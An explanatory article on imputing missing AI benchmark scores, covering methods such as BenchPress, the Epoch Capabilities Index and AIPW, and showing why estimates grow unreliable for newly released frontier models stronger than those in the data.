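# Why score imputation fails for newly released frontier models and novel capabilities

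## What is score imputation, and what does it assume about a new model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so the public record has many gaps. Score imputation uses statistical methods to estimate a model's missing scores by comparing its known scores with those of other models. The methods come largely from recommender systems, which estimate how a viewer would rate an unseen film from that viewer's other ratings and everyone else's.

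The method learns from the scores of source models to estimate the missing scores of a target model. When the target resembles several source models, the estimates are often within a few points of the true scores. They are less reliable for a newly released frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability at the time.

### The score table and its empty cells

Imputation starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, in which a cell is filled if someone has published that result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built such a table in May 2026 from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. Their raw collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of cells filled. They merged near-duplicate rows and columns, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least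 8. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the cells. Their August 2026 update has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of cells filled. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about 19% of the cells.

Many scores are missing partly because a full set of evaluations can take days and thousands of dollars. A bigger reason is that models and benchmarks age. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Developers therefore have little reason to run a new model on a test that its predecessors already did very well on, and few people run old models on new tests. Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that developers' reports may be cherry-picked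 and runs its own evaluations partly to offset this.

So the missing scores are not spread randomly across the table. Popular models have plenty of scores on popular benchmarks, but whole regions of the table are almost empty. The standard mathematical guarantees for completing a table assume that every cell was equally likely to be missing, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their table violates this assumption.

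### What people use the estimates for

One use of score imputation is to skip evaluations. A developer tests a model many times during training, to compare saved stages of the run or different designs, and again at release. If a few measured results (the seed scores) predict the others closely enough, the developer can run only those benchmarks and estimate the other scores. On the May 2026 table, five benchmarks were enough to recover the models' public scores with a typical error of 3.93 points. This somewhat understates the method's error, because the search chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which the error was calculated, and the measured scores count as errors of zero.

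The other use is to complete composite indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number per model. Averaging only the scores each model has reported would favor models that took easier tests. RankedAGI, a site that ranks 212 models across 72 benchmarks, addresses this by estimating every missing result. It has measured results for 16% of its model-benchmark pairs and simulates the other 84%. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis sometimes shows an estimated index score on a model's page while its independent evaluation is pending. Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a gallery of model data, records the estimate in such cases.

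The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also provides estimates of missing scores, but without filling in the empty cells. It fits a curve for each benchmark using only real scores, and these curves give an expected score for any model on any benchmark, including those the model hasn't been run on. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

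### Why a few scores can predict many

Score imputation depends on scores being correlated across benchmarks. For example, a model that does well on competition mathematics tends to do well on coding too. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues formalize this in *Certifiable Evaluation*. Each model has a short list of numbers describing its capabilities, and each benchmark has a list of the same length describing what it requires. A score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two lists, plus noise. Each position in the lists is a factor, a hidden quantity that affects scores on many benchmarks. A table is low-rank if a few factors nearly reproduce it. With two factors, a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells but takes only 434 numbers to describe.

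The ECI is the case with a single factor. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The curve has the shape of an S. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, show the difference. A model needs about 35 index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. For scale, the index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

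Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach, say that a single number cannot capture a model's capabilities. They used one to see how well the simplest version would work.

The logit turns the S-curve into a straight line, which is easier to work with. The logit of a percentage score *s* is log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), using the natural logarithm. Scores of 50, 73, 88 and 95 have logits of roughly 0, 1, 2 and 3, so equal steps on the logit scale correspond to smaller and smaller changes in points as a score nears 100. The same is true near 0. The logit of the ECI curve is $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, which is linear in capability.

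### How BenchPress fills a cell

The method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, BenchPress, allows more than one factor and proceeds in four steps.

1. Take the logit of every percentage score, after nudging scores of exactly 0 or 100 inward so that the result stays finite. Ratings that are not percentages, such as chess-style Elo ratings, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each column: subtract the column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A value of 1 now means "one standard deviation above the average of the models that took this benchmark".
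3. Estimate each missing cell from a model offset, a benchmark offset and a correction.
4. Undo the standardisation and the logit, which brings the estimate back to a percentage.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{m\cdot} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{\cdot b} - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{mb}$ is the estimated standardised score of model *m* on benchmark *b*. The mean of all filled cells is $\bar{x}$, the mean of the model's filled cells is $\bar{x}_{m\cdot}$, and the mean of the benchmark's is $\bar{x}_{\cdot b}$. The first bracket is the model offset, which measures how strong the model is overall, and the second is the benchmark offset. The numbers $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$ belong to the model, $v_{b1}$ and $v_{b2}$ belong to the benchmark, and their products form the correction. The correction has rank 2 because it uses two such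 pairs, the number that gave the lowest error on hidden scores in this table. If a model is relatively strong at coding and a benchmark depends on coding skill, the product is positive and the estimate rises.

Standardising sets every column's mean to zero, so $\bar{x}$ and the benchmark offset both vanish, leaving only the model's average standing plus the correction. If only the strongest models have been tested on a hard benchmark, a middling result among them enters the model's average as a zero, just like a middling result on a test that every model took. The correction has to account for the stronger comparison group.

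Alternating least squares finds the *u*'s and *v*'s. The algorithm starts from random values, holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and solves for the models' numbers that best match the filled cells. It then holds the models' numbers fixed, solves for the benchmarks' numbers, and keeps alternating. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of all the squared *u*'s and *v*'s discourages large corrections based on little evidence. BenchPress averages the results of ten random starts.

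### One cell by hand

This example uses three source models P, Q and R, a target model T, and three benchmarks. T has no score on benchmark C. Each cell below gives the score and, in brackets, its logit rounded to the nearest half.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 (0) | 27 (−1) | 5 (−3) |
| Q | 73 (1) | 50 (0) | 27 (−1) |
| R | 88 (2) | 73 (1) | 73 (1) |
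| T | 82 (1.5) | 62 (0.5) | ? |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example calculates the means and standard deviations from the source models alone, though BenchPress would include T's two visible scores. The column means of the logits are 1, 0 and −1, and the standard deviations are 0.82, 0.82 and 1.63. After standardising, P scores −1.22 on all three benchmarks, Q scores 0 and R scores 1.22. One factor, overall strength, therefore describes the source models perfectly. The model offsets already capture this factor, so the correction is zero.

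T's standing is (1.5 − 1)/0.82 = 0.61 on A and (0.5 − 0)/0.82 = 0.61 on B. The average of the two, 0.61, is its estimated standing on C. Converting this back to logits gives −1 + 0.61 × 1.63 = 0, which is a score of 50%. The column average, a cruder guess, would have been 35%.

Real tables are never this tidy. If the source models had departed from their offsets in a regular pattern, the correction would not be zero. A correction of only 0.2 for T on C would move the estimate from 50% to 58%.

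### How accurate the estimates are

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's scores, fitted BenchPress to the rest, and repeated this with different random splits. The median absolute error was 4.63 points, so half of the estimates were closer than that to the true score. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of 10.04 points. BenchPress's error was 4.43 points on the August 2026 table, and 2.87 and 2.89 points on tables the researchers rebuilt from two public collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever.

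An error of 4.6 points is close to the noise in the recorded scores, since changing the software that runs a benchmark can shift a score by more than 5 points. The logit transform helps only modestly. Using raw scores instead raises the median error, as a percentage of the true score, from 7.8% to 8.3%.

However, a median does not show how large the errors are in the worse half of the estimates, and the error for a single model varies about 40-fold across the 84 models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested its method, MatrixFormer, on a released version of the BenchPress table using root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors. MatrixFormer received up to 15 scores for each held-out model and had an error of 0.907, compared with 1.179 for a standard regression method that did hardly better than guessing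 column averages. This is a reduction of about a quarter, whereas BenchPress more than halved the median error. The two tests differ in design as well as in measure, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with many small errors and a few large ones.

The random test also makes prediction easier by leaving visible half of the target model's own scores and all the scores of its contemporaries and successors. A model has no successors on its release day, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a separate test on new releases using only older models.

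### What a new model can break

The estimate for T in the worked example depended on three assumptions about T. The most obvious is that T's scores follow the factors learned from P, Q and R. Those three models always rose and fell together on A, B and C, so the method could not represent a model that is strong on A and B but weak on C. Developers do build models with uneven strengths like these. When Ho and colleagues compared their one-number predictions with real scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. The residual is the part of a score that the factors do not account for, and a new training recipe can enlarge it on benchmarks where it used to be small.

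The method also assumes that each benchmark's curve continues beyond the observed range. This can fail at the top because of flaws in the test. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at 43% for its three lower tiers, and rescales the scores to compensate. Without that adjustment, a curve that approaches 100% would predict scores that no model could reach. At the bottom, if every source model scores near zero, the data give little information about where the curve will start to climb or how steeply.

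Finally, some source model has to resemble the target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their method, BenchPress, cannot reliably predict a model whose profile of scores has no close neighbour in the table. Errors grew when they removed every model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or above. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a similar limit in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, which studies how to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a subset of its questions. All 11 methods they tested across 19 benchmarks relied on similarity between models, and accuracy dropped markedly for targets stronger than the source models.

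Predicting T's score on C was interpolation, because T falls between the source models Q and R on both benchmarks it has taken. The estimate of 50% also falls between their scores of 27% and 73% on C. Suppose a stronger model scores 95% on A and 88% on B. Its standing is 2.45 on both, twice that of R, and the same formula puts it at 95% on C. This is extrapolation, because the model lies outside the range of the source models. No source model has scored above 73% on C, so the last 22 points of the estimate depend entirely on the assumption that the relationship stays linear above that score. If a fifth of the questions on C had wrong answer keys, the model could answer every question correctly and still score only 80%.

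With more than one factor, a new model can fall outside the range of earlier models even if it isn't the strongest so far. For example, if a model of average overall strength has a larger gap between its coding and mathematics abilities than any earlier model, predicting its scores requires extrapolating along the factor that separates the two.

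## How accurate are imputed scores for models that have just been released?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models as if each had just been released. For each one, they fitted the method only to models released earlier, revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores, and compared the estimates for the rest with the real results. The typical model had a median absolute error of 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

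BenchPress made larger errors on the scores it had to estimate. Seed scores counted as predictions with zero error, so including ten of them lowers the median considerably. A rough correction, worked out below, puts the typical error at a little over 6 points with five seed scores and between 5 and 6 with ten.

### The release test

The targets run from DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025). DeepSeek-R1 was an early reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Each target also needed more than 20 scores in the May 2026 table, so that enough scores stayed hidden when ten were visible. The researchers set the release window and the score threshold using only release dates and coverage, before looking at any errors, so they did not pick targets to suit their method.

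They drew the seed scores at random, repeated each setting ten times, and took the median result for each target. The predictions for DeepSeek-R1 were based on 23 older models, and those for GPT-5.1 on 59. The table below lists 11 of the 27 targets, ordered by how many scores each has.

| Target model | Scores in table | Older models | Error, 1 seed score | Error, 5 seed scores | Error, 10 seed scores |
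|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 27 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 44 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 28 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 30 | 49 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 34 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 59 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 44 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 34 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 47 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
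| GPT-5 | 67 | 52 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 56 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 | 34 | 43 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

With one seed score, the errors ranged from 4.3 points for GPT-5 nano to 14.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. The model offset in BenchPress's formula then equals the target's standing on that single benchmark. This leaves almost nothing for the correction to fit, so BenchPress gives the target the same standing on every benchmark. If the seed score comes from a test on which GPT-5 is unusually weak, the estimates for its other benchmarks will tend to be too low.

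More seed scores average out such accidents and help the correction account for where the target model is strong or weak. With five seed scores, the error ranged from 2.9 to 7.5 points across targets, and was 7.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.9 for o3-mini, both early reasoning models. The typical error as a percentage of the true score fell from 15.57% with one seed score to 8.40% with five and 5.02% with ten. GPT-4.1 nano was the only target whose error in points rose when the number of seed scores increased from five to ten.

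### Seed scores count as perfect predictions

The error with ten seed scores in the release test, 2.57 points, is suspiciously low. BenchPress had only those ten scores and data from older models to work with. Its error was higher, at 4.63 points, on an easier task in which the researchers hid a random half of every model's scores. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so about 15 stayed visible, and BenchPress could also use data from models released around the same time as the target or later.

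In the release test, the median error covers the revealed seed scores as well as the estimates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that revealed cells "contribute zero error to the pooled metric".

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. When ten of them are used as seeds, their errors are zero by definition, and only the other 11 scores have real errors. The median of all 21 errors is the 11th smallest, and the zeros fill the first ten places, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. The 0.5 points in the table is therefore the error of the single best estimate in a typical draw. The median of the 11 real errors alone would be the sixth smallest of them.

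With five seed scores, Grok 3 Beta's figure is the sixth smallest of 16 real errors, and with one it is the tenth smallest of 20, which is almost a true median. The reported number would fall as seed scores were added even if the estimates did not improve at all. For a target with *n* scores, *k* of them seeds, it sits at place

$$\frac{n+1}{2} - k$$

among the *n* − *k* real errors, counting from the smallest. (For an even *n* this falls halfway between two errors, and the median is their average.) The distortion matters less for a model with many scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79, so its ten-seed figure is the 30th smallest of 69 real errors, where the true median would be the 35th. It also has the highest ten-seed error of all 27 targets.

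The full set of results shows the same pattern. With ten seed scores, the median error is 1.5 points for the 12 targets that have 30 scores or fewer, and 3.7 points for the other 15. With one seed score, when the rule hardly matters, the medians are much closer, at 7.8 and 9.2 points.

The error on the hidden scores alone can be estimated roughly by assuming that error sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small misses and steadily fewer large ones. Each target's true median error can then be calculated from its reported figure and its place in the list. For the typical target, this median is about 9.6 points with one seed score, 6.4 with five and 5.7 with ten. A half-normal distribution, which has fewer large misses, gives 6.1 with five and 5.2 with ten. Under either assumption, going from five seed scores to ten lowers the median error by less than a point, whereas in the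 published figures the error nearly halves.

Counting measured scores as exact is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how accurate a completed scorecard will be, since the measured part will be right. But someone looking at one imputed score for a new model needs to know the error of the imputed scores alone, and 2.57 points understates that error.

### Benchmarks that no earlier model had taken

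The researchers also dropped any hidden score that BenchPress could not predict. BenchPress can usually fill every cell, but if no earlier model has been run on a benchmark, it has no mean or standard deviation to convert a model's relative standing back into a percentage.

New models often come with new benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers tend to report newer models on different sets of tests from older ones. If BenchPress can't predict a score, the release test drops it, so the failure isn't counted, though it matters to anyone who wanted the estimate. Dropping scores also lowers the median error further, because it removes real errors and leaves the zeros. If two of Grok 3 Beta's 11 hidden scores had been dropped, ten of the remaining 19 values would have been zeros and its median error would have been exactly zero. Its reported error of 0.5 suggests that typically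 at most one was dropped.

One reason for so few losses may be that the test separates old from new by the model's release date, not the score's date. The dataset published with the paper, *benchpress score matrix*, lists a source and test settings for each score but no publication date. An older model's row can therefore contain results that appeared after the target model came out, and a real release-day table would have had more gaps. For example, the contest behind the AIME 2026 benchmark took place after all 27 releases, so no scores on it were available on any of those release days.

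Another line of work predicts scores on new benchmarks from written descriptions. In *Look Before you Leap* (2025), Park, Mendes and colleagues had GPT-5, with web search, predict results on newly released datasets, and they call its performance competitive but imperfect. Their experiment tests predictions for new datasets, while the release test covers new models. A frontier release often combines the two, and neither experiment measures the error when both the model and the benchmark are new.

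### The strongest models fall outside the window

The release test's window ends with GPT-5.1, so the test leaves out the five models that rank highest on the table's main factor, general capability: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In all, 24 of the table's 84 models came out later than GPT-5.1 or at about the same time.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos left out the latest releases because BenchPress would have predicted them from almost the whole table, which they did not consider a meaningful historical test. This is a weak reason, because predicting GPT-5.5's scores from the other models available at its release is exactly what users of imputed scores have to do whenever a new model comes out.

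Requiring more than 20 scores removed another ten models from inside the window, including gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4.1. This threshold is sensible for measuring error, but people most need imputed scores for models with few published ones.

The researchers ran one experiment on the newest models, to check how many factors BenchPress should use. They removed the latest 17 models from the table (all 16 of its 2026 releases and one from December 2025), then used the older models and two thirds of each removed model's scores to predict the rest. Two factors still gave the lowest percentage error on the logit scale, while one, two and three factors did about equally well on untransformed scores. This is mildly reassuring, since it shows that the two-factor pattern does not depend on having near-copies of the target in the table. However, the method still learned its factors from older models,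 so if the 2026 models differed from one another in some new way, it could not have detected this, and adding a third factor would not have helped.

The researchers repeated their random-hiding comparison of 329 configurations on the August 2026 table, and BenchPress's settings had the lowest median error in points. But the release test still uses the May table, so the August table has not settled the matter either.

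### Half the errors are larger than the median

Each figure in the release test is a median over targets, and each target's figure is a median over its scores. The researchers chose medians so that a few very large misses would not dominate, but as a result the figures do not show how large those misses were.

In one example, BenchPress was given ten of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores and had to estimate 69 others. Assuming that no cells dropped out, the model's error of 5.7 points was the 30th smallest of the 69, so the remaining 39 estimates, more than half, missed by at least that much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a widely tested model, and the table included five older models from Anthropic.

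Errors of this size matter most when models have similar scores. In the random-hiding test, BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs of models whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. Across all pairs, including near-ties, it correctly ordered 83.8%. A new frontier model and its nearest rivals are often only a few points apart, so an imputed score can easily put them in the wrong order.

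### Recent and similar source models reduce the error

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested nine factors that might make a model's scores hard to predict, such as its size, its company and how many of its scores are known. The results below on age, similar models, number of known scores and score level all remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

To test whether the age of the source models matters, they sorted the 84 models by release date and split the list into thirds. They then predicted the newest third twice, once from the oldest third alone and once from the middle third alone, with three seed scores for each target. The oldest third ends just before Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and the newest begins with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The middle third gave lower errors (p = 0.002; chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in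 a thousand tries). Both groups had 28 models, so the advantage did not come from having more of them. It may come partly from models released closer together tending to have been tested on the same benchmarks.

Having data on more older models does not make up for missing recent ones. In the release test, 23 to 39 older models were available for the first 13 targets, and 43 to 59 for the last 14. With one seed score, the median error was 9.2 points in both groups. With five, it fell only from 5.6 points in the first group to 4.7 in the second.

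Accuracy depends on having similar models in the table as well as on age. The rise in error after all close peers were removed is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004 for the error in points), though some of it may reflect having less data, since a target can have many close peers. Two milder changes had no clear effect: deleting three quarters of the scores that the target shared with its closest peer, and removing all models from the target's own company. So a new company's first model need not be hard to predict if the table already contains models with a similar profile. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also found that prediction depends on similar models, and conclude that it "fails just when it is most needed", on new models of unknown ability.

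Imputation is more accurate when more scores are known for both the model and the benchmark. Errors rose when the researchers hid three quarters of each model's scores instead of half (p < 0.001). They also selected 23 benchmarks with scores from at least 30 models and varied how many of those scores BenchPress was given. The median error was 5.83 points with five scores per benchmark, 4.96 with ten and 4.69 with twenty. A new model is at a disadvantage in both respects because it has few scores of its own and many of its benchmarks are new.

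### Why strong models can look easy to predict

When scores were hidden at random, models with higher scores were easier to predict, and the link was strong for both percentage errors and errors in points (p < 0.001). This seems to contradict the evidence above, because it suggests that frontier releases should be safe to impute.

Part of the explanation is that the same error on the logit scale produces a smaller error in points when a score is high. An overestimate of 0.5 logits turns a true score of 50% into 62%, but 95% into only 97%. As a percentage of the true score, the error shrinks even more, because the true score is larger.

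The rest probably comes from the makeup of the finished May 2026 table, which has many recent, capable models but fewer that resemble its weakest entries, such as Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hiding half of GPT-5's scores at random still leaves 31 models in the table that are no older than GPT-5, including its direct successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those successors did not exist when GPT-5 came out, so the finding describes strong models some months after release, once others have caught up.

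In the release test, imputed scores were less accurate for GPT-5 than for its smaller and weaker versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. With one seed score, the error was 14.0 points for GPT-5, 6.1 for mini and 4.3 for nano, even though mini and nano were both among the source models for GPT-5. With five seed scores the gap narrowed, to 4.7 points for GPT-5, 4.3 for mini and 2.9 for nano.

OpenAI released o3, o4-mini and the three GPT-4.1 models in April 2025. All five have between 35 and 48 scores in the table, so the scoring rule affects them about equally. With five seed scores, the errors were 5.9 points for o3, 6.1 for o4-mini, and between 3.3 and 4.8 for the GPT-4.1 models. The stronger models were harder to predict at release, although stronger models were easier to predict when scores were hidden at random. This comparison covers only five models, and strength may not be the only cause,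 because o3 and o4-mini were also reasoning models when the table held few of those.

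## What happens when the new model is stronger than every model in the data?

Most methods for predicting benchmark scores become much less accurate. In an experiment by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, a regression missed the true score by an average of 2.9 points when source and target models were a random mix, but by 13.6 points when every target was stronger than every source. Ignoring the source models and averaging the target's own results on 50 random questions gave an error of 4.6 points.

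### Predicting one benchmark from 50 questions

For each benchmark in the experiment, the target model answers 50 questions, and the method predicts its score on the full set. Score imputation is harder in one respect, because the target has answered no questions from the benchmark being predicted. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats the two tasks as separate lines of research. Methods that predict from a subset of questions usually need each source model's result on each question, while score imputation methods use only total scores.

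But the two tasks have the same structure. With models as rows and questions as columns, the data form a table of ones and zeros in which most of the target's row is empty. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 methods. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), fills that row using a few factors, much as BenchPress fills a score table. If patterns learned from weak models make PCA's predictions for strong ones inaccurate, the same could happen with BenchPress.

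The size of the errors doesn't carry over to score imputation, because PCA worked directly on right and wrong answers, without the logit transform, and questions within a benchmark usually have more in common than separate benchmarks do. Sampling questions also provides a fallback that score imputation lacks, since a model's average on 50 random questions is a fair estimate of its full score, but its average on five benchmarks is not an estimate of its score on a sixth.

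### Random targets and stronger targets

The researchers used 19 benchmarks: six from HELM-Lite and five from GLUE, which are both suites of language tests; seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly released models; and the image-recognition test ImageNet. For each benchmark, they had question-by-question results from between 83 and 448 models.

They divided the models in two ways and repeated each experiment 100 times. In the random split, 75% of the models served as sources and the other 25% as targets. In the strength split, they ranked the models by their full score on the benchmark and used the weakest 50% as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. They left out the 20% in between to create a gap between the strongest source and the weakest target.

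The table gives the average error in points across all 19 benchmarks.

| Method | Random split, 50 questions | Strength split, 50 questions | Strength split, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA (low-rank) | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

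The plain average doesn't use the source models, so the choice of split hardly affects it. It is slightly more accurate for strong models because their results vary less from sample to sample. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 7.1 points for a model whose true score is 50% and 5.7 points for one whose true score is 80%.

The regression gives each of the 50 questions a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of a source model's answers comes close to its full score. It then applies the same weights to the target's answers. In the random split, this method beat the plain average on every benchmark. An elaborate version, which tries 10,000 random sets of questions and keeps the best, had the lowest error of any method in that split, at 2.7 points. In the strength split, its error rose to 12.8 points, and it did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks.

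Item response theory did much better than the regression. It fits the same kind of S-curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. GP-IRT blends this prediction with a weighted average of the target's measured answers. Without blending, the error in the strength split was 5.1 points, still far below the regression's. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the form of the method, and an S-curve seems to extrapolate better than a weighted sum. But with or without blending, item response theory did slightly worse than the plain average, which needs no source models.

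### More questions barely help the regression

In the strength split, asking the target 200 questions instead of 50 cut the plain average's error from 4.6 points to 2.0, but the regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1. Extra answers reduce the random error from sampling questions, but most of the regression's error is systematic because it turns those answers into a score using weights fitted to weaker models.

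If the target is stronger than the sources, it is better to ask it more questions than to use a cleverer prediction method. The plain average with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. In the random split, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the regression reached 2.9 with only 50. These averages don't support Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's claim that doubling the sample also lets the plain average beat every other method in that split.

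### Correcting a prediction with the target's own answers

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) is an established statistical technique for missing data, which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted to benchmarks. In the strength split, it was the only method with a lower average error than the plain average, which it beat on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It works as follows for each target model.

1. Draw 50 questions at random and run the target on them.
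2. Fit a regression that predicts the target's result on a question from the source models' results on that question, using the 50 answered questions as training data.
3. Use the regression to predict the target's result on every question in the benchmark, and average these predictions.
4. On the 50 answered questions, calculate how far the predictions fell short of the real results on average, and add that amount.

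After some rearranging, the formula is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } z}\hat{s}(z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sampled } z}\bigl(s(z) - \hat{s}(z)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions in the benchmark, $n$ is the number sampled, $s(z)$ is 1 if the target got question $z$ right and 0 if not, and $\hat{s}(z)$ is the prediction.

Suppose the target gets 45 of the 50 sampled questions right, or 90%. The predictions also average 90% on those questions, but only 84% on the whole benchmark, because the source models did better on the sampled questions than on the rest. AIPW's estimate is 84%. If every prediction were ten points lower, the averages would be 80% on the sample and 74% overall, but the correction would add ten points, and the estimate would still be 84%. If the source models' results don't help predict which questions the target will get right, the regression predicts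 the same result for every question, and the estimate is the target's average on the sample, 90%.

This correction makes AIPW a consistent estimator, meaning its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, even if the regression is poor. The ordinary regression has no such safeguard. It is fitted on other models to predict a full score from 50 answers, whereas AIPW uses the target's own answers to estimate which questions are hard for the target.

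A consistent estimator can still be imprecise. AIPW's advantage over the plain average depends on $\rho$, the correlation between predicted and real results on individual questions. It can remove a share of up to

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}$$

of the plain average's variance, which is roughly the square of its typical error. With 50 questions, AIPW lowered the error by 30.4% in the random split and 12.6% in the strength split. For a large benchmark, those figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.7 and 0.5. When a target is very different from the source models, the questions they got wrong are a poorer guide to the ones it will get wrong, so there is less variance to remove.

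The advantage also shrinks as the sample takes up more of the benchmark. In the strength split, which included some small benchmarks, it was only 2.3% with 200 sampled questions. RTE, for example, a GLUE test of whether one sentence follows from another, has 277 questions.

AIPW can't correct an imputed score in a score table, because it needs answers from the benchmark it is predicting and an imputed score has none. The same formula could estimate a new model's average over a fixed list of benchmarks if someone chose the seed benchmarks at random, but developers choose which results to publish. Even with random selection, it would correct only the average, not the score on any particular benchmark.

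### Measuring how similar two models are

To test whether unfamiliar models really are harder to predict, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how often a target and a source model agree, meaning that both get a question right or both get it wrong. Two strong models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The similarity of a target to $M$ source models is

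$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{sources}}\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models agree. The expected share, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ for models that score $p$ and $q$. The value is 1 for two models with identical results and 0 for two that agree only as often as chance predicts.

This similarity measure partly reflects the gap in strength between two models. Suppose a target model scores 90%, a source model scores 60%, and the target correctly answers every question that the source does. They agree on 70% of the questions, against 58% expected by chance, so their similarity is 0.12/0.42, or 0.29. That is the highest value possible for two models with these scores. For models scoring 70% and 60%, the maximum is 0.78. A much stronger model therefore counts as unfamiliar even if it has the same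 order of strengths and weaknesses as the source.

The researchers then compared similarity with prediction error, after dividing each model's error by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ because scores near 50% are harder to estimate from a sample. For the regression, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, so less similar models tended to have larger errors. AIPW's errors also rose as similarity fell, while the plain average's errors showed little relation to similarity. But a correlation of −0.2 is weak, since similarity would then account for only 4% of the variation in errors. The link helps explain why methods fail on groups of models, but it is much less useful for judging a single prediction.

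The trade-off is clearer on ImageNet. AIPW with 50 questions had a lower average error than the plain average with 100, but the plain average with 100 was better for the least similar models.

*HoloCosm* (2026), another method for shortening benchmarks, includes a bound that formalizes this dependence. The paper expresses the target's results as a weighted combination of the source models' results plus a residual. The error on the target is then at most the weighted errors on the source models plus a term that grows with the residual. Choosing questions that work well for the source models reduces only the first term.

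### A second test without the gap

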